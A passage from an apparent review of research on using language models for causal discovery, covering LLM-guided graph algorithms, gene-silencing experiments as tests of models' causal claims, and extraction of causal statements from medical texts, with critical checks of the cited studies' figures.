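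The team also used the data to remove edges from the finished graph. Deleting half of them cut F1 on the respiratory graph from 71% to 31%, and 11 of the 13 or so deleted edges were correct. However, the paper describes deleting the edges with the lowest p-values first, and a low p-value is evidence that two variables are associated. This experiment therefore can't show whether the data could have identified GPT-4's mistakes. In another experiment, the researchers ruled out some of the pairs that GPT-4 had left unconnected. Ruling out a quarter of them lowered F1 on the Alzheimer's graph from 62% to 58%, as one might expect given that GPT-4 had missed 10 of the 19 edges.

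Simulation also made the task easier than it would be with real patient records. The simulated patients follow the experts' graph exactly, so if the experts wrongly left out an effect of sex on tau, the data lack that effect too. Every patient has a value for every variable, including bodily processes in the complications graph that doctors can't observe directly. The data also meet PC's requirement that no hidden confounder affects two variables. The results show that data can help recover the graph that generated them, but they don't show whether real records would correct a model's answers or mislead the algorithm.

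### Lung cancer records without a true graph

Du, Zheng and colleagues applied their method, LLM-CD, to two sets of real records. One covered health check-ups of 200,000 people at a large Chinese hospital, and the other covered 4,630 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. They presented the method in *Causal Discovery through Synergizing Large Language Model and Data-Driven Reasoning* at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2025.

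LLM-CD uses a language model at every stage of the PC algorithm. The model, GPT-4 in the main results, first selects the variables relevant to lung cancer, reducing 230 columns in the Chinese data to 16 or 51. PC then tests for independence at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and LLM-CD uses the model's answer only when p is between 0.04 and 0.06. Next, the model can keep, remove or reverse each arrow that PC has drawn, and it chooses a direction for each undirected edge. A program looks for loops, and the model chooses which edge to delete from each.

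The model has little influence on the independence tests, since few p-values fall in such a narrow range. It has much more influence on the direction of the arrows, because it can reverse even those whose direction the data determine.

In the last stage, a simple statistical predictor estimates who has lung cancer from the variables that the graph shows as direct causes of the disease. LLM-CD then reruns the earlier stages on the people the predictor got wrong, and merges the graphs from three rounds. This selection can itself create false associations, known as collider bias, because whether the predictor is wrong about someone depends on both the supposed causes and the cancer. For example, if it labels every smoker as having cancer and every non-smoker as healthy, its mistakes are healthy smokers and non-smokers with cancer. In that group, smoking appears to prevent cancer perfectly.

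Nobody knows the true graph for either dataset, so Du and colleagues mainly judged each graph by how well its supposed causes of lung cancer predicted the disease. This is a poor test of causation, because a graph that wrongly listed signs of lung cancer as causes could do very well. For example, an illustration in the paper shows lung cancer being predicted from smoking and lung nodules, but a nodule on a scan may be the cancer itself.

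The paper's largest reported gain is a 403.93% improvement in recall on the 16-variable data, from 18% for GPT-4 alone to 90% for LLM-CD. LLM-CD's accuracy on the same data was 7%. About one person in 148 had lung cancer, assuming the paper's ratio of 147 to 1 is printed backwards, as its other figures imply, so about 270 of the 40,000 people in the test group would have had the disease. The published figures imply that LLM-CD labelled about 37,600 people as having cancer, and that about 240 of them had it. Labelling that many people at random would have found about 254 cases.

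AUROC, which does not depend on the classification threshold, rose from 0.53 to 0.61. With 51 variables, it rose from 0.50 to 0.71. These gains are real but modest if the figures are right, but there is reason to doubt the figures. When the researchers tried seven models on the 51-variable data, AUROC ranged from 0.20 to 0.90, and each value was within about 0.02 of the recall. There is no reason for the two measures to match so closely. On MIMIC-IV, recall could not improve because GPT-4 and most of the other methods had already reached 100%, and precision stayed at about 53%.

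The expert ratings are better evidence for the method. Ten specialists scored each edge from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted an average of 7 or more as correct. On the Chinese data, 12 of LLM-CD's 17 edges passed, compared with 6 of GPT-4's 19. On MIMIC-IV, the counts were 11 of 16 and 7 of 18. The ratings don't measure how many edges each graph missed, and Du and colleagues don't say whether the experts knew which method had produced each edge. Still, the ratings suggest that the combination removed many claims that specialists would reject.

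LLM-CD's reported error on Child, the older graph of heart disease in newborns, is inconsistent with the number of edges it drew. The paper gives an error of 0.21 for LLM-CD and 0.24 for PC alone, using the same measure as Abdulaal and colleagues (1 − F1). But LLM-CD drew 15 edges on average and Child has 25, so the error would be 0.25 even if all 15 were right. The researchers also tried 20 causal verbs in the prompt. "Causes" gave the published 0.21, and the other 19 all did worse than PC alone.

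### The case against letting a model decide

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (June 2025), Xingyu Wu and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that a model's answers should not determine whether an edge exists or which way it points, even indirectly as "prior knowledge" given to an algorithm. The model should only help the algorithm search for good graphs, and every decision should rest on a statistical score or test.

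Like Chi and colleagues, they base their theoretical argument on word order. A language model splits the probability of a text into one term per word:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph makes each variable depend only on its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, X_n) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ)

Wu and colleagues give an example in which rain wets the ground and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. In the causal graph, rain has no further influence on walking once the ground is known to be wet. But a language model still uses the word "rain" when it predicts the words about walking. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

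This conclusion does not follow. The first equation holds for any joint distribution in any order, so it can't rule out a particular causal structure. A model that takes "rain" into account can still learn that rain makes no difference once the text has mentioned wet ground. Also, one equation is about words in a text and the other is about events in the world. At most, the argument shows that training a model to predict words does not guarantee correct causal answers.

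Their experiments are stronger evidence of unreliability. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on passages that stated a causal relation. Some models did much worse when the passage mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it had no explicit causal word. Precision and recall fell as the researchers added up to 150 words between cause and effect. However, the experiments tested extraction, and all six models are now old.

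In another experiment, the researchers gave the models 100 rows of numbers for three variables and asked which variables were related. The models did slightly better with numbers of one or two significant digits than with more precise ones, and no better than guessing with the most precise. Pasting data into the prompt raised the F1 score of the stronger of two OpenAI models on only 5 of 14 standard graphs. These results are a good reason not to paste patient records into a prompt, but they do not count against the methods above, which leave the calculations to statistical software.

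Wu and colleagues also criticise methods that add a bonus for agreeing with the model to a statistical score such as BDeu. They say that the two numbers belong to different probability spaces, so adding them is mathematically wrong. But Bayes' rule requires exactly this sum if the bonus is the logarithm of a genuine prior probability:

log P(graph | data) = log P(data | graph) + log P(graph) + constant

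They also make a better objection: a model's stated confidence is usually not a genuine probability, so the size of the bonus is arbitrary. With enough patients, the data term will outweigh a mistaken bonus wherever the data can distinguish two graphs. But BDeu gives equivalent graphs the same score, so the model's answer would always determine the choice between them.

Wu and colleagues argue that so many studies report good results because researchers often put the answer in the prompt. They tested GPT-4 on 14 standard graphs, using either hand-edited background text, which often stated the true causal relations, or text from sources such as Wikipedia. GPT-4 proposed fewer false edges with the edited text. This shows that such prompts can inflate a score, but not how many published studies used them. The hints that Patel and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini are one clear case. The combined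 score rejected few of GPT-4's false edges with either kind of text, so researchers can't assume that the data will filter out a model's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues do allow a model to guide a search. In their tests on ten standard graphs, the model chose which pairs of variables to leave out at the start and suggested changes to candidate graphs. They then ranked the candidates using a statistical score. Guidance from GPT-4 improved the results, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as conventional ways of changing the graphs. GPT-4 had memorised some of these graphs, so the benefit might be smaller for a new disease.

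Using a language model to guide the search for a causal graph gives it more influence over the result than it may seem. If the model excludes a pair of variables and the search never restores that pair, the model's answer alone rules out an edge between them. When several equivalent graphs tie for the best score, the search returns the first one it reaches, so the model's guidance can determine the direction of an arrow.

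### Using guesses only to order the tests

*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method that limits the model's influence more carefully, and examines when an unreliable expert, human or machine, can safely help an algorithm. Hiremath and colleagues accept much of the criticism by Wu and colleagues and add an example of how badly a fixed constraint can fail. Suppose smoking causes yellow fingers, a cough and lung cancer, but an expert wrongly insists that smoking is unconnected to anything. PC will then never hold smoking fixed when it tests the other three variables, so even with unlimited data it will draw false edges between all three and miss every true edge.

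In Guess2Graph, the expert's guesses change only the order in which the algorithm runs its tests. The order matters because PC removes edges as it goes. It tests each edge while holding different combinations of neighbouring variables fixed, so more neighbours mean more tests, and each test could remove a true edge by mistake.

Guess2Graph first tests the edges that the expert thinks are false, because removing them reduces the number of tests that could wrongly remove a true edge. Suppose that severity and death are truly connected, but severity also has two false neighbours. PC may test the severity–death edge four times, holding fixed neither neighbour, each one alone, or both. If each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding independence, PC keeps the edge with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. If PC has already removed the two false neighbours, it tests the edge once and keeps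 it with a probability of 90%.

Hiremath and colleagues prove that, as the number of patients grows, the probability of recovering the true graph approaches 100% whatever the expert guesses. The result requires independence tests that become reliable with enough data, as well as PC's usual assumptions, including that there are no unmeasured common causes. The algorithms decide only which variables are connected, so the guarantee can't cover directions that observational data can't determine.

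The second result, for limited data, applies to gPC-Guess, a version of PC redesigned to act on guesses sooner by testing each pair with combinations of every size before moving to the next. Its chance of getting all the connections right rises with the accuracy of the guesses. If that accuracy is at least 50%, gPC-Guess does at least as well on average as the same algorithm without guidance. This result does not compare it with standard PC, which starts with the smallest combinations because those tests are more reliable. For a guided version of standard PC, the researchers could prove an improvement only within each round of tests, not for the final graph.

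The proof also assumes that each guess is right independently and with the same probability, whether or not the edge exists. On the Alzheimer's graph, GPT-4 was more accurate when there was no edge. It left at least 32 of the 36 unconnected pairs (89%) unconnected, but connected only 9 to 13 of the 19 connected pairs, depending on how many of its errors were reversed arrows. Its mistakes may not be independent either, since GPT-4o-mini sometimes missed every edge from sex at once. Such guesses would probably still put more false edges than true ones at the front of the queue, but the theorem does not guarantee a benefit.

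Hiremath and colleagues tested the method with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 records from a 2005 dataset of 11 proteins in single cells. Claude's guesses improved the F1 of gPC-Guess by 15%, putting it about 10 percentage points ahead of the methods without guidance. The accepted graph has been public for two decades, so Claude had probably seen it. In tests with simulated experts, guesses worse than chance lowered F1 by about 8%, so bad guesses can do harm when data are limited. Good guesses helped less as the number of records grew.

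Guess2Graph is safe largely because it leaves the hardest question alone. Even a perfect order of tests would leave the severity triangle without arrowheads.

### Accepting only changes that fit the data

*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lets a model propose directions, but checks each proposal against the data. It starts with an algorithm's graph or the model's own, whichever has the better BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The model then suggests adding, deleting or reversing one edge at a time. A program rejects any change that creates a loop or fails to improve BIC, and gives the model a list of rejected changes so that it doesn't repeat them. The paper does not prove that this leads to the true graph.

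The researchers tested two open models on simulated data from four older graphs. The F1 scores for the larger model, Qwen3-32B, combined with the FCI algorithm were:

| Graph | Qwen3-32B alone | FCI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 100% | 33% | 87% |
| Asia | 92% | 36% | 88% |
| Child | 52% | 18% | 25% |
| Alarm | 34% | 52% | 57% |

The paper's headline improvement of "53.8%" is a difference in percentage points, from 33% to 87% on Cancer. FCI's precision and recall there imply that its graph had 20 arrows, one in each direction between every pair of the five variables, so almost any change would have improved it. The model alone was already perfect on Cancer, so the combination made its answer worse, as it also did on Asia and Child. On Alarm, F1 rose, but so did the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to correct the graph, from 30.0 to 31.2.

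Results were better with AVICI, a neural network trained to infer graphs from data. On Alarm, the combination needed 17.8 corrections on average, compared with 19.4 for AVICI alone and 61.8 for Qwen3-32B alone. The paper reports a "44.0%" reduction from Qwen3-32B alone, but 44.0 is the difference in the number of corrections, and the percentage reduction is 71%. The improvement over AVICI alone is much smaller, at 1.6 corrections. Even so, the scoring step excluded most of the errors that Qwen3-32B made alone on this larger graph.

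Unlike hospital records, Peng and colleagues' data also included simulated experiments that set each variable in turn, which can show which way an arrow points. With observational records alone, reversing an arrow to produce an equivalent graph would leave the true BIC unchanged, so the program would have no sound basis for accepting the reversal. It would normally keep the direction in the starting graph, which may have come from the language model.

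## Gene-silencing experiments as a test of a model's causal claims

Most of the reference answers so far came from experts, so a model can repeat the experts' shared mistakes and still be marked correct. The result of an experiment doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Doctors can't run an experiment for every arrow in a medical graph, but biologists can come close for genes by silencing one at a time in living cells and measuring how the others respond. *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology* (Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) used such an experiment to check a model's claims about 100 cancer genes.

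### How silencing a gene reveals its effects

Cells make proteins from copies of their genes called messenger RNA (mRNA). In a technique called CRISPR interference, a guide molecule leads a blocking protein to a chosen gene, and the cell makes much less of that gene's mRNA. In a procedure called Perturb-seq, researchers add a mixture of these guides to a large population of cells, so chance largely determines which gene is silenced in each cell. They then measure each cell's mRNA and identify its guide.

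A gene-silencing experiment works like a randomised trial on cells. Because cells receive the guides by chance, those with a silenced gene should not differ systematically from control cells in any other way, which rules out confounding. The experiment also shows the direction of causation. If silencing gene A changes the activity of gene B, but silencing B doesn't change the activity of A, then A affects B. Observational data might show only that the activity of the two genes rises and falls together, as with insomnia and depression in the first section.

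Newsham and colleagues used data that Joseph Replogle and colleagues published in 2022. The data came from K562 cells, a laboratory line descended from a patient with chronic myeloid leukaemia. From the genes that were both silenced and measured in the experiment, Newsham's team chose the 100 mentioned most often in cancer abstracts. Each gene could affect 99 others, which gives 9,900 possible causal links.

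For each possible arrow, the researchers compared the second gene's mRNA in cells lacking the first gene with its mRNA in control cells. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. At the usual 5% threshold, 9,900 tests would produce about 495 false alarms if no gene affected any other, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects to 5%. The resulting graph has 201 arrows, 2% of those possible.

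Some of these arrows represent indirect effects. If silencing A lowers C, and the drop in C lowers B, the test shows an effect of A on B. The model was also asked about indirect effects, so the question matched the reference answer, unlike the questions in the lung cancer study.

An effect found in the experiment is stronger evidence for a causal arrow than a missing effect is against one. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) reports that the essential-gene part of the K562 data has 10,691 control cells but an average of only 188 cells for each silenced gene, so a weak effect could easily go unnoticed. The experiment also measures only mRNA, so it would miss one protein switching another on or off without changing how much mRNA the cell makes.

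### Scores a little better than guessing

The model was Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google that runs on a single graphics processor. For each ordered pair, the researchers asked it to "quantify the extent to which" one gene has a causal effect on the other, as a probability between 0 and 1. This wording conflates the strength of an effect with the probability that it exists, but AUROC depends only on how the answers rank the pairs. The researchers restarted the model after every question so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

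They also varied the prompt. Some versions named the type of cancer, explained that the effects would be on mRNA, or described the experiment. Others added a standard description of each gene or passages from research articles that mentioned both. These are some of the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Information about the two genes | No context | Cancer type and mRNA | Cancer type, mRNA and experiment |
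|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.587 | 0.625 | 0.623 |
| Gene descriptions | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.600 |
| Published passages | 0.551 | 0.567 | 0.586 |
| Published passages, with a caution | 0.547 | 0.562 | 0.575 |

The best score, 0.625, is the highest of 35 combinations of context and gene information. Each score is an average of ten runs that barely differed. The larger uncertainty comes from having only 201 true effects, which by a standard approximation puts a margin of about 0.04 on either side of each score. Gemma therefore did only a little better than chance. If the scores it gave to true and false arrows follow bell curves of equal width, testing the top-ranked tenth of the pairs would find about 40 of the 201 effects, compared with 20 in a tenth chosen at random.

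For comparison, the researchers scored STRING, a database that combines laboratory results, computer predictions and text mining to rate how closely proteins are associated. Its AUROC was 0.460, slightly worse than guessing. STRING was not designed to show causation and gives each pair of proteins one undirected score, so the researchers tested it on a version of the graph without arrowheads. The two AUROCs therefore come from different tasks, and STRING's low score mainly shows that association between proteins is a poor predictor of what happens when a gene is silenced. *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result in four cell lines, where known physical contact between two genes' proteins predicted an effect with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.54.

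### One pair of genes, six prompts

Newsham and colleagues examined one pair of genes, ATR and CD47, using several versions of the prompt. ATR helps cells respond to damaged DNA, and CD47 codes for a surface protein that helps cells avoid destruction by the immune system. In the experiment, silencing ATR changed CD47, but silencing CD47 had no detectable effect on ATR.

| Added to the prompt | ATR affects CD47 | CD47 affects ATR |
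|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Type of cancer | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gene descriptions | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Passages reporting the effect | at least 0.75 | 0.00 |
| A false statement denying the effect | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Contradictory statements | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Given only the names, Gemma assigned the correct direction a higher probability than the incorrect one, though both were low. Adding the passages raised its answer sharply, but they reported that drugs blocking ATR reduce CD47, so Gemma could extract the answer instead of inferring it. A single false sentence lowered the answer to zero. Gemma's answers depended heavily on the text it was given, which helps only when that text is correct.

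The gene descriptions were accurate but made prediction worse. ATR's covered DNA repair, CD47's covered cell adhesion, and neither mentioned the other gene. When asked to reason step by step, Gemma wrote that "a lack of known direct interactions" suggested a low probability, treating the absence of a published link as evidence of no effect. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve scores over the full set of pairs, and a detailed form of it lowered AUROC by 0.07 in one version.

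### Why published evidence did not help

Adding published passages lowered AUROC in all seven experimental contexts. Warning Gemma that the passages might not apply to the experiment lowered it further in all seven. This seems to conflict with the ATR example, but few gene pairs have passages that state the answer so plainly. The researchers collected the passages with PubTator, an automated tool that searches biomedical articles, by looking for reports that two genes interacted or were associated or correlated. Such reports often give no causal direction.

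The researchers then checked whether pairs with published passages were more likely to show an effect in the experiment:

| | Ordered pairs | Effects in the experiment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With published passages | 5,762 | 123 | 2.1% |
| Without | 4,138 | 78 | 1.9% |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but that doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that there is "no correlation" between the literature and the experiment. At the 95% confidence level, effects could be anywhere from 14% less common to 50% more common among pairs with passages than among pairs without. But even at the upper end, nearly all the pairs with passages would show no effect. The comparison also counts only whether passages exist, not what they claim, so it can't show that papers reporting a specific causal effect are usually wrong.

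Newsham and colleagues suggest that the passages introduced uncertainty and made Gemma less likely to give high probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every probability by the same proportion would leave the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. The passages must have lowered some probabilities proportionally more than others, or pushed so many to the same value that they could no longer be ranked.

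Their other explanation, that few papers cover the mechanisms this experiment disturbs, is more convincing. Cancer researchers study many kinds of tumour and often measure proteins or patient survival, whereas this experiment measured mRNA in one cell line. K562 cells also lack a working version of TP53, one of the most studied cancer genes, so many of its published effects could not appear in them. Naming the cancer type and the measurement improved Gemma's score, as expected if context was the problem. The passages may simply have raised the scores of much-studied pairs, which were hardly more likely than the rest to have an effect. Comparing Gemma's answers for pairs with many passages and pairs with few would test this.

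The result also depended partly on the scoring. In an alternative analysis, the researchers added every indirect arrow that Gemma's arrows implied, so that A → C and C → B also gave A → B. Passages then helped in some cases, and the best score, 0.607, came from a prompt that included them. The researchers suggest that literature may be more useful to a model for finding direct effects than indirect ones.

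Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (*SynthPert*, 2025) found similar problems with a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When it explained experimental results, it treated gaps in the literature on poorly studied genes as if they meant there was no link. The researchers also trained a smaller model on o4-mini's explanations. Adding information from pathway databases to the smaller model's prompts lowered its AUROC by 0.07. They attribute this drop to the length of the prompts, so its cause may differ from that of Gemma's decline.

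### High scores without knowing which gene was silenced

Newsham and colleagues calculated AUROC over all 9,900 pairs together, so their result doesn't show whether Gemma could tell which silencings affect a given gene. Suppose researchers silence 100 genes and measure two others. One is a stress gene that responds to 80 of the 100 silencings, and the other responds to two. A program that ignores which gene was silenced and always gives the stress gene the higher score would have an AUROC of 0.90. If the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each measured gene, the program would score 0.5.

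This happens with real data too. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that in Replogle's K562 data, a gene's variance alone predicted whether it would respond to a silencing, with an AUROC of 0.881. Gemma had no access to such measurements, but it could have learned from its training text that some genes respond to almost everything, and part of its score of 0.625 may reflect this.

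Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating AUROC separately for each measured gene. On the four cell lines, Llama 3 8B, a model about the size of Gemma, scored between 0.48 and 0.52 without relevant experimental results, no better than guessing. When the prompt included results for related genes, it scored between 0.58 and 0.61. Averaging those results without a language model gave 0.55 to 0.58, so most of the improvement came from the experimental results. A common mistake was reversing the causal direction, for example by predicting that silencing a gene would change something upstream of it.

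Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They also developed a method that looks up experiments on related genes or drugs and sorts them by whether they changed the measured gene. A language model can then weigh this evidence, or a simple formula can count it as votes.

| Experiment | Method | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, gene by gene |
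|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, melanoma cells | GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 0.666 | 0.492 |
| Drugs, melanoma cells | GPT-5.4 mini with sorted evidence | 0.980 | 0.556 |
| Drugs, melanoma cells | Votes, no language model | 0.989 | 0.574 |
| Gene silencing, K562 cells | Qwen3.5-9B, standard prompt | 0.511 | 0.485 |
| Gene silencing, K562 cells | Qwen3.5-9B with sorted evidence | 0.816 | 0.607 |
| Gene silencing, K562 cells | Votes, no language model | 0.956 | 0.711 |

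With a standard prompt, neither model could predict which drugs or gene silencings would affect a given gene, though their explanations were biologically plausible. Sorted evidence helped both models, but the votes alone did better. GPT-5.4 mini's near-perfect score of 0.980 mostly reflects how often each gene responds to drugs in general.

### Larger models

Newsham and colleagues expected larger models and reasoning models to do better. None of the later studies repeats their test on the same 100 genes, but several have compared stronger models with similar experiments.

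Phillips and colleagues asked o4-mini to predict whether silencing one gene would raise another gene's expression, lower it or leave it unchanged. It was right 52% of the time, whereas always answering "unchanged" would have been right about 86% of the time. It found 62% of the genes whose expression rose, but only 12% of its predictions of a rise were correct. The smaller model, trained on o4-mini's explanations of known results, was right 89% of the time. That is only three points better than always answering "unchanged", but its gene-by-gene AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 is much stronger evidence that it had learned something about the effects of silencing specific genes.

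*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the drug company Genentech, tests whether models can predict the results of CRISPR screens, which alter thousands of genes and record an outcome such as whether the cells survive a drug. In each of its 1,920 test cases, the model reads a description of a screen and lists the 100 genes most likely to matter. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the general models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.157 and 0.147, ahead of models built for biology. But listing the genes that had mattered most often in earlier screens of the same kind scored 0.133. Using one run of an experiment to predict a repeat of it scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro, so noise in the experiments does not explain the low scores.

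On 19 screens published after September 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 0.111. De Brouwer and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the model had memorised older results. But the score for the list of frequent genes, which uses only screens from before 2021, fell by a similar proportion, to 0.089. The new screens also differed in kind, as 17 of the 19 measured molecular activity, compared with about one in eight of the older test screens. Gemini 3 Pro's higher scores on screens from highly cited papers are a better sign of memorisation. All the models also listed too many genes known for their links to disease, which is consistent with favouring what people write about most.

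*CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one task, models judged whether a cell line depends strongly, moderately or hardly at all on a particular gene for its growth. The best model was right in 57.5% of 240 cases, and adding more biological information did not consistently help. In another task, models chose which of two cell lines was more sensitive to a drug. They were 13 percentage points more accurate when the prompt included each line's real responses to other drugs than when the researchers swapped the two lines' responses. As in the studies by Wu and Yuan, models made good use of closely related experimental results.

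*Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It started with a simple program that predicts the effects of silencing a gene from the measured effects of silencing related genes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any special training, improved the predictions by changing which genes counted as related. The model selected which experiments to use, but the predictions still came from the measurements.

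*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the chain of genes leading from the silenced gene or drug to the measured effect. Some models reached the right answer through faulty logic or steps that pointed the wrong way. The experiments had measured only the final effect, so the researchers took the reference chains from databases of known interactions and kept those consistent with the result. A model could therefore lose points for a correct mechanism that nobody has recorded.

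These experiments may not remain a fair test for long. *PertMind* (2026) trains a language model by rewarding it for predicting measured gene responses. A model trained this way needs to be tested on results it has not seen. De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add newly published screens to their benchmark every quarter.

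## Extracting causal statements from guidelines, papers and clinical notes

Some of Newsham and colleagues' prompts to Gemma already stated the answer, so the model only had to extract it. Because most medical knowledge exists as text, a model that reliably extracted causal statements could turn thousands of guidelines, papers and patients' notes into causal graphs. Researchers have tested models on all three kinds of document. The reference answers in these tests record what the text claims, or what its writers believed, whether or not that is true.

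### Reading one sentence

Suppose a doctor writes, "Ibuprofen caused her kidney injury." A model should mark "ibuprofen" as the cause and "her kidney injury" as the effect, and draw an arrow from the first to the second. Small changes in wording make the task harder:

| Wording | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen did not cause her kidney injury." | The sentence denies the relation |
| "Ibuprofen may have caused her kidney injury." | The doctor is unsure |
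| "Her kidney injury developed after she started ibuprofen." | "After" may mean only that one event followed the other |
| "She started ibuprofen on Monday. By Friday her kidneys were failing." | The cause is implied, and the relation spans two sentences |
| "The cause of her kidney injury is unknown." | A causal word appears without a causal relation |

A program that searched for the word "cause" would wrongly accept the first and last of these and miss the one about Monday and Friday. *A Survey on Extraction of Causal Relations from Natural Language Text* (2021) gives examples of connecting words, such as "after" and "as", that are causal in some sentences but not in others.

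Researchers have to decide which sentences count as causal. Anuyah and colleagues excluded reported beliefs, negated claims, hypothetical claims, and sentences whose cause was only a vague "it". These strict rules make scoring easier, but they can discard useful information. For example, a doctor deciding whether to stop a patient's ibuprofen would want to know that a colleague suspected it was causing harm.

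People also disagree about what "cause" means. Zadrozny (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models*, lists seven senses of the word in medical writing, ranging from a statistical association to one thing directly producing another. He puts the usual agreement between human annotators at 30% to 70%. A model can therefore lose points for using a definition that some annotators would accept.

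### Misread texts and mistaken texts

An extracted causal statement can be false because the model misread the text or because the text was wrong. Suppose dehydration damaged a patient's kidneys, but her doctor blamed ibuprofen in the clinical note. A model that extracts "ibuprofen → kidney injury" has read the note correctly and would be scored as correct, although ibuprofen did not cause the injury. If the doctor had written that ibuprofen was not the cause, the model could have extracted the same false statement by missing the "not".

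Anyone can catch a misreading by checking the source sentence, but catching an error in the source itself takes outside evidence, such as a trial or a better analysis of patient data. Better models will misread less often, yet they will still extract the mistaken claims in a text. If ten papers repeated the same confounded result, a perfect extractor would find the same false causal link ten times, and a researcher who counted papers might take this as strong support.

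Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) annotated 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts for *PubMedCausal*, and they state that they did not check whether the causal claims were true. Some of the causal relations they marked aren't biological. In one passage, the writers found a fertility test safe and "consequently" supported its use. The annotators marked the test's safety as the cause and the writers' support as the effect. That is a fair reading of "consequently", but the relation explains why the writers supported the test, so it would not belong in a causal graph of infertility.

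### Guidelines on diabetes in pregnancy

Clinical guidelines should be a good source of causal statements because experts write them carefully and base them on reviews of the evidence. In *Causality extraction from medical text using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Gopalakrishnan, Garbayo and Zadrozny (2024) used seven documents on gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. Two annotators marked causes, effects, actions and conditions. In one sentence, "pregnant persons with gestational diabetes" is the cause, a higher risk of complications is the effect, and early treatment is the action. A condition specifies when something applies, such as "if blood sugar stays high".

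The researchers compared GPT-4 with BioBERT, a much smaller model trained on biomedical text. They trained BioBERT further on part of the annotated guidelines, but gave GPT-4 at most 20 examples in its prompt. BioBERT had an average F1 of 72%. GPT-4 scored 27% with no examples, 60% with ten and 28% with twenty. The researchers do not explain the drop at twenty examples. Because 60% is the best of six results, a user who had to choose the number of examples in advance might have done much worse.

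The scores for each label show where the two models differed:

| Label | BioBERT | GPT-4 with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 65% | 66% |
| Effect | 78% | 76% |
| Action | 73% | 69% |
| Condition | 71% | 29% |
| Average | 72% | 60% |

Nearly all of BioBERT's lead over GPT-4 comes from identifying conditions, many of which GPT-4 labelled as causes. The two models were about equal on causes and effects, which matter most for a causal graph. The human annotators also agreed least about conditions, with an F1 of 67%.

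The comparison is also less exact than the table suggests. The researchers scored BioBERT on every word but GPT-4 on whole phrases, because GPT-4 miscounted when labelling each word and sometimes dropped or altered parts of the sentence. The paper also gives BioBERT's average as 61% in one passage and 72% elsewhere, without explaining the difference. If the lower figure is right, BioBERT had almost no lead.

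A third model, Llama 2, appeared to do best, with an F1 of 76%. But it gave no label for 26% of its phrases, and the researchers left these out of the score. Counting them as misses would reduce its F1 to roughly 65%.

### Trained readers and prompted readers

Other studies have also found that small models trained on annotated examples do better than larger models that only receive a prompt. *Prompting or Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports this for biomedical and general text. In a larger test, models had to decide whether each passage in the abstracts that Kunle-John and colleagues annotated contained a causal relation. PubMedBERT, another small biomedical model, reached an F1 of 74% after training on half of the passages. The best prompted model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached 41%. Only 13% of the passages were causal, so labelling every passage causal would have given an F1 of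 23%. Llama found 64% of the causal passages, but 70% of the passages it labelled causal were not.

The trained models probably do better partly because they learn the annotators' rules. Two people labelling the same passages agreed 90% of the time, but so few passages were causal that they would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. PubMedBERT was trained on 15,000 examples of the team's decisions, while Llama got its best result without any. When the researchers tested their trained PubMedBERT on another set of abstracts, about genes that cause disease, its F1 fell to 14%. It did better on some other collections, so it had also learned something general about causal language.

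Even the trained model, PubMedBERT, often missed implied causes. It found 84% of passages with at least one explicitly worded relation, but only 50% of those in which every relation was implied. The paper also reports that when a prompted model extracted the cause and effect, it scored 39% on implied relations and 88% on explicit ones. These scores probably show how well the model labelled the type of relation once it had found one. They can't measure how many relations it found, because the same analysis gives 97% for relations within one sentence, which make up 97% of the data, while the model's overall extraction score was at most 68%.

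The passages also leave out most statements of trial results and doses, which a doctor would want to know, because the team made annotation easier by removing every passage that contained a number.

All of the prompted models in these studies are now well behind the best ones. Zadrozny, who co-wrote the guideline study, later tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 news stories translated from Chinese. Each model extracted pairs of causally related events and then reviewed the other's list for errors. Gemini rejected 19 of GPT-5's 213 pairs, and GPT-5 rejected 28 of Gemini's 225. Zadrozny checked those 28 and judged 13 to be real errors, 10 borderline and 5 probably correct.

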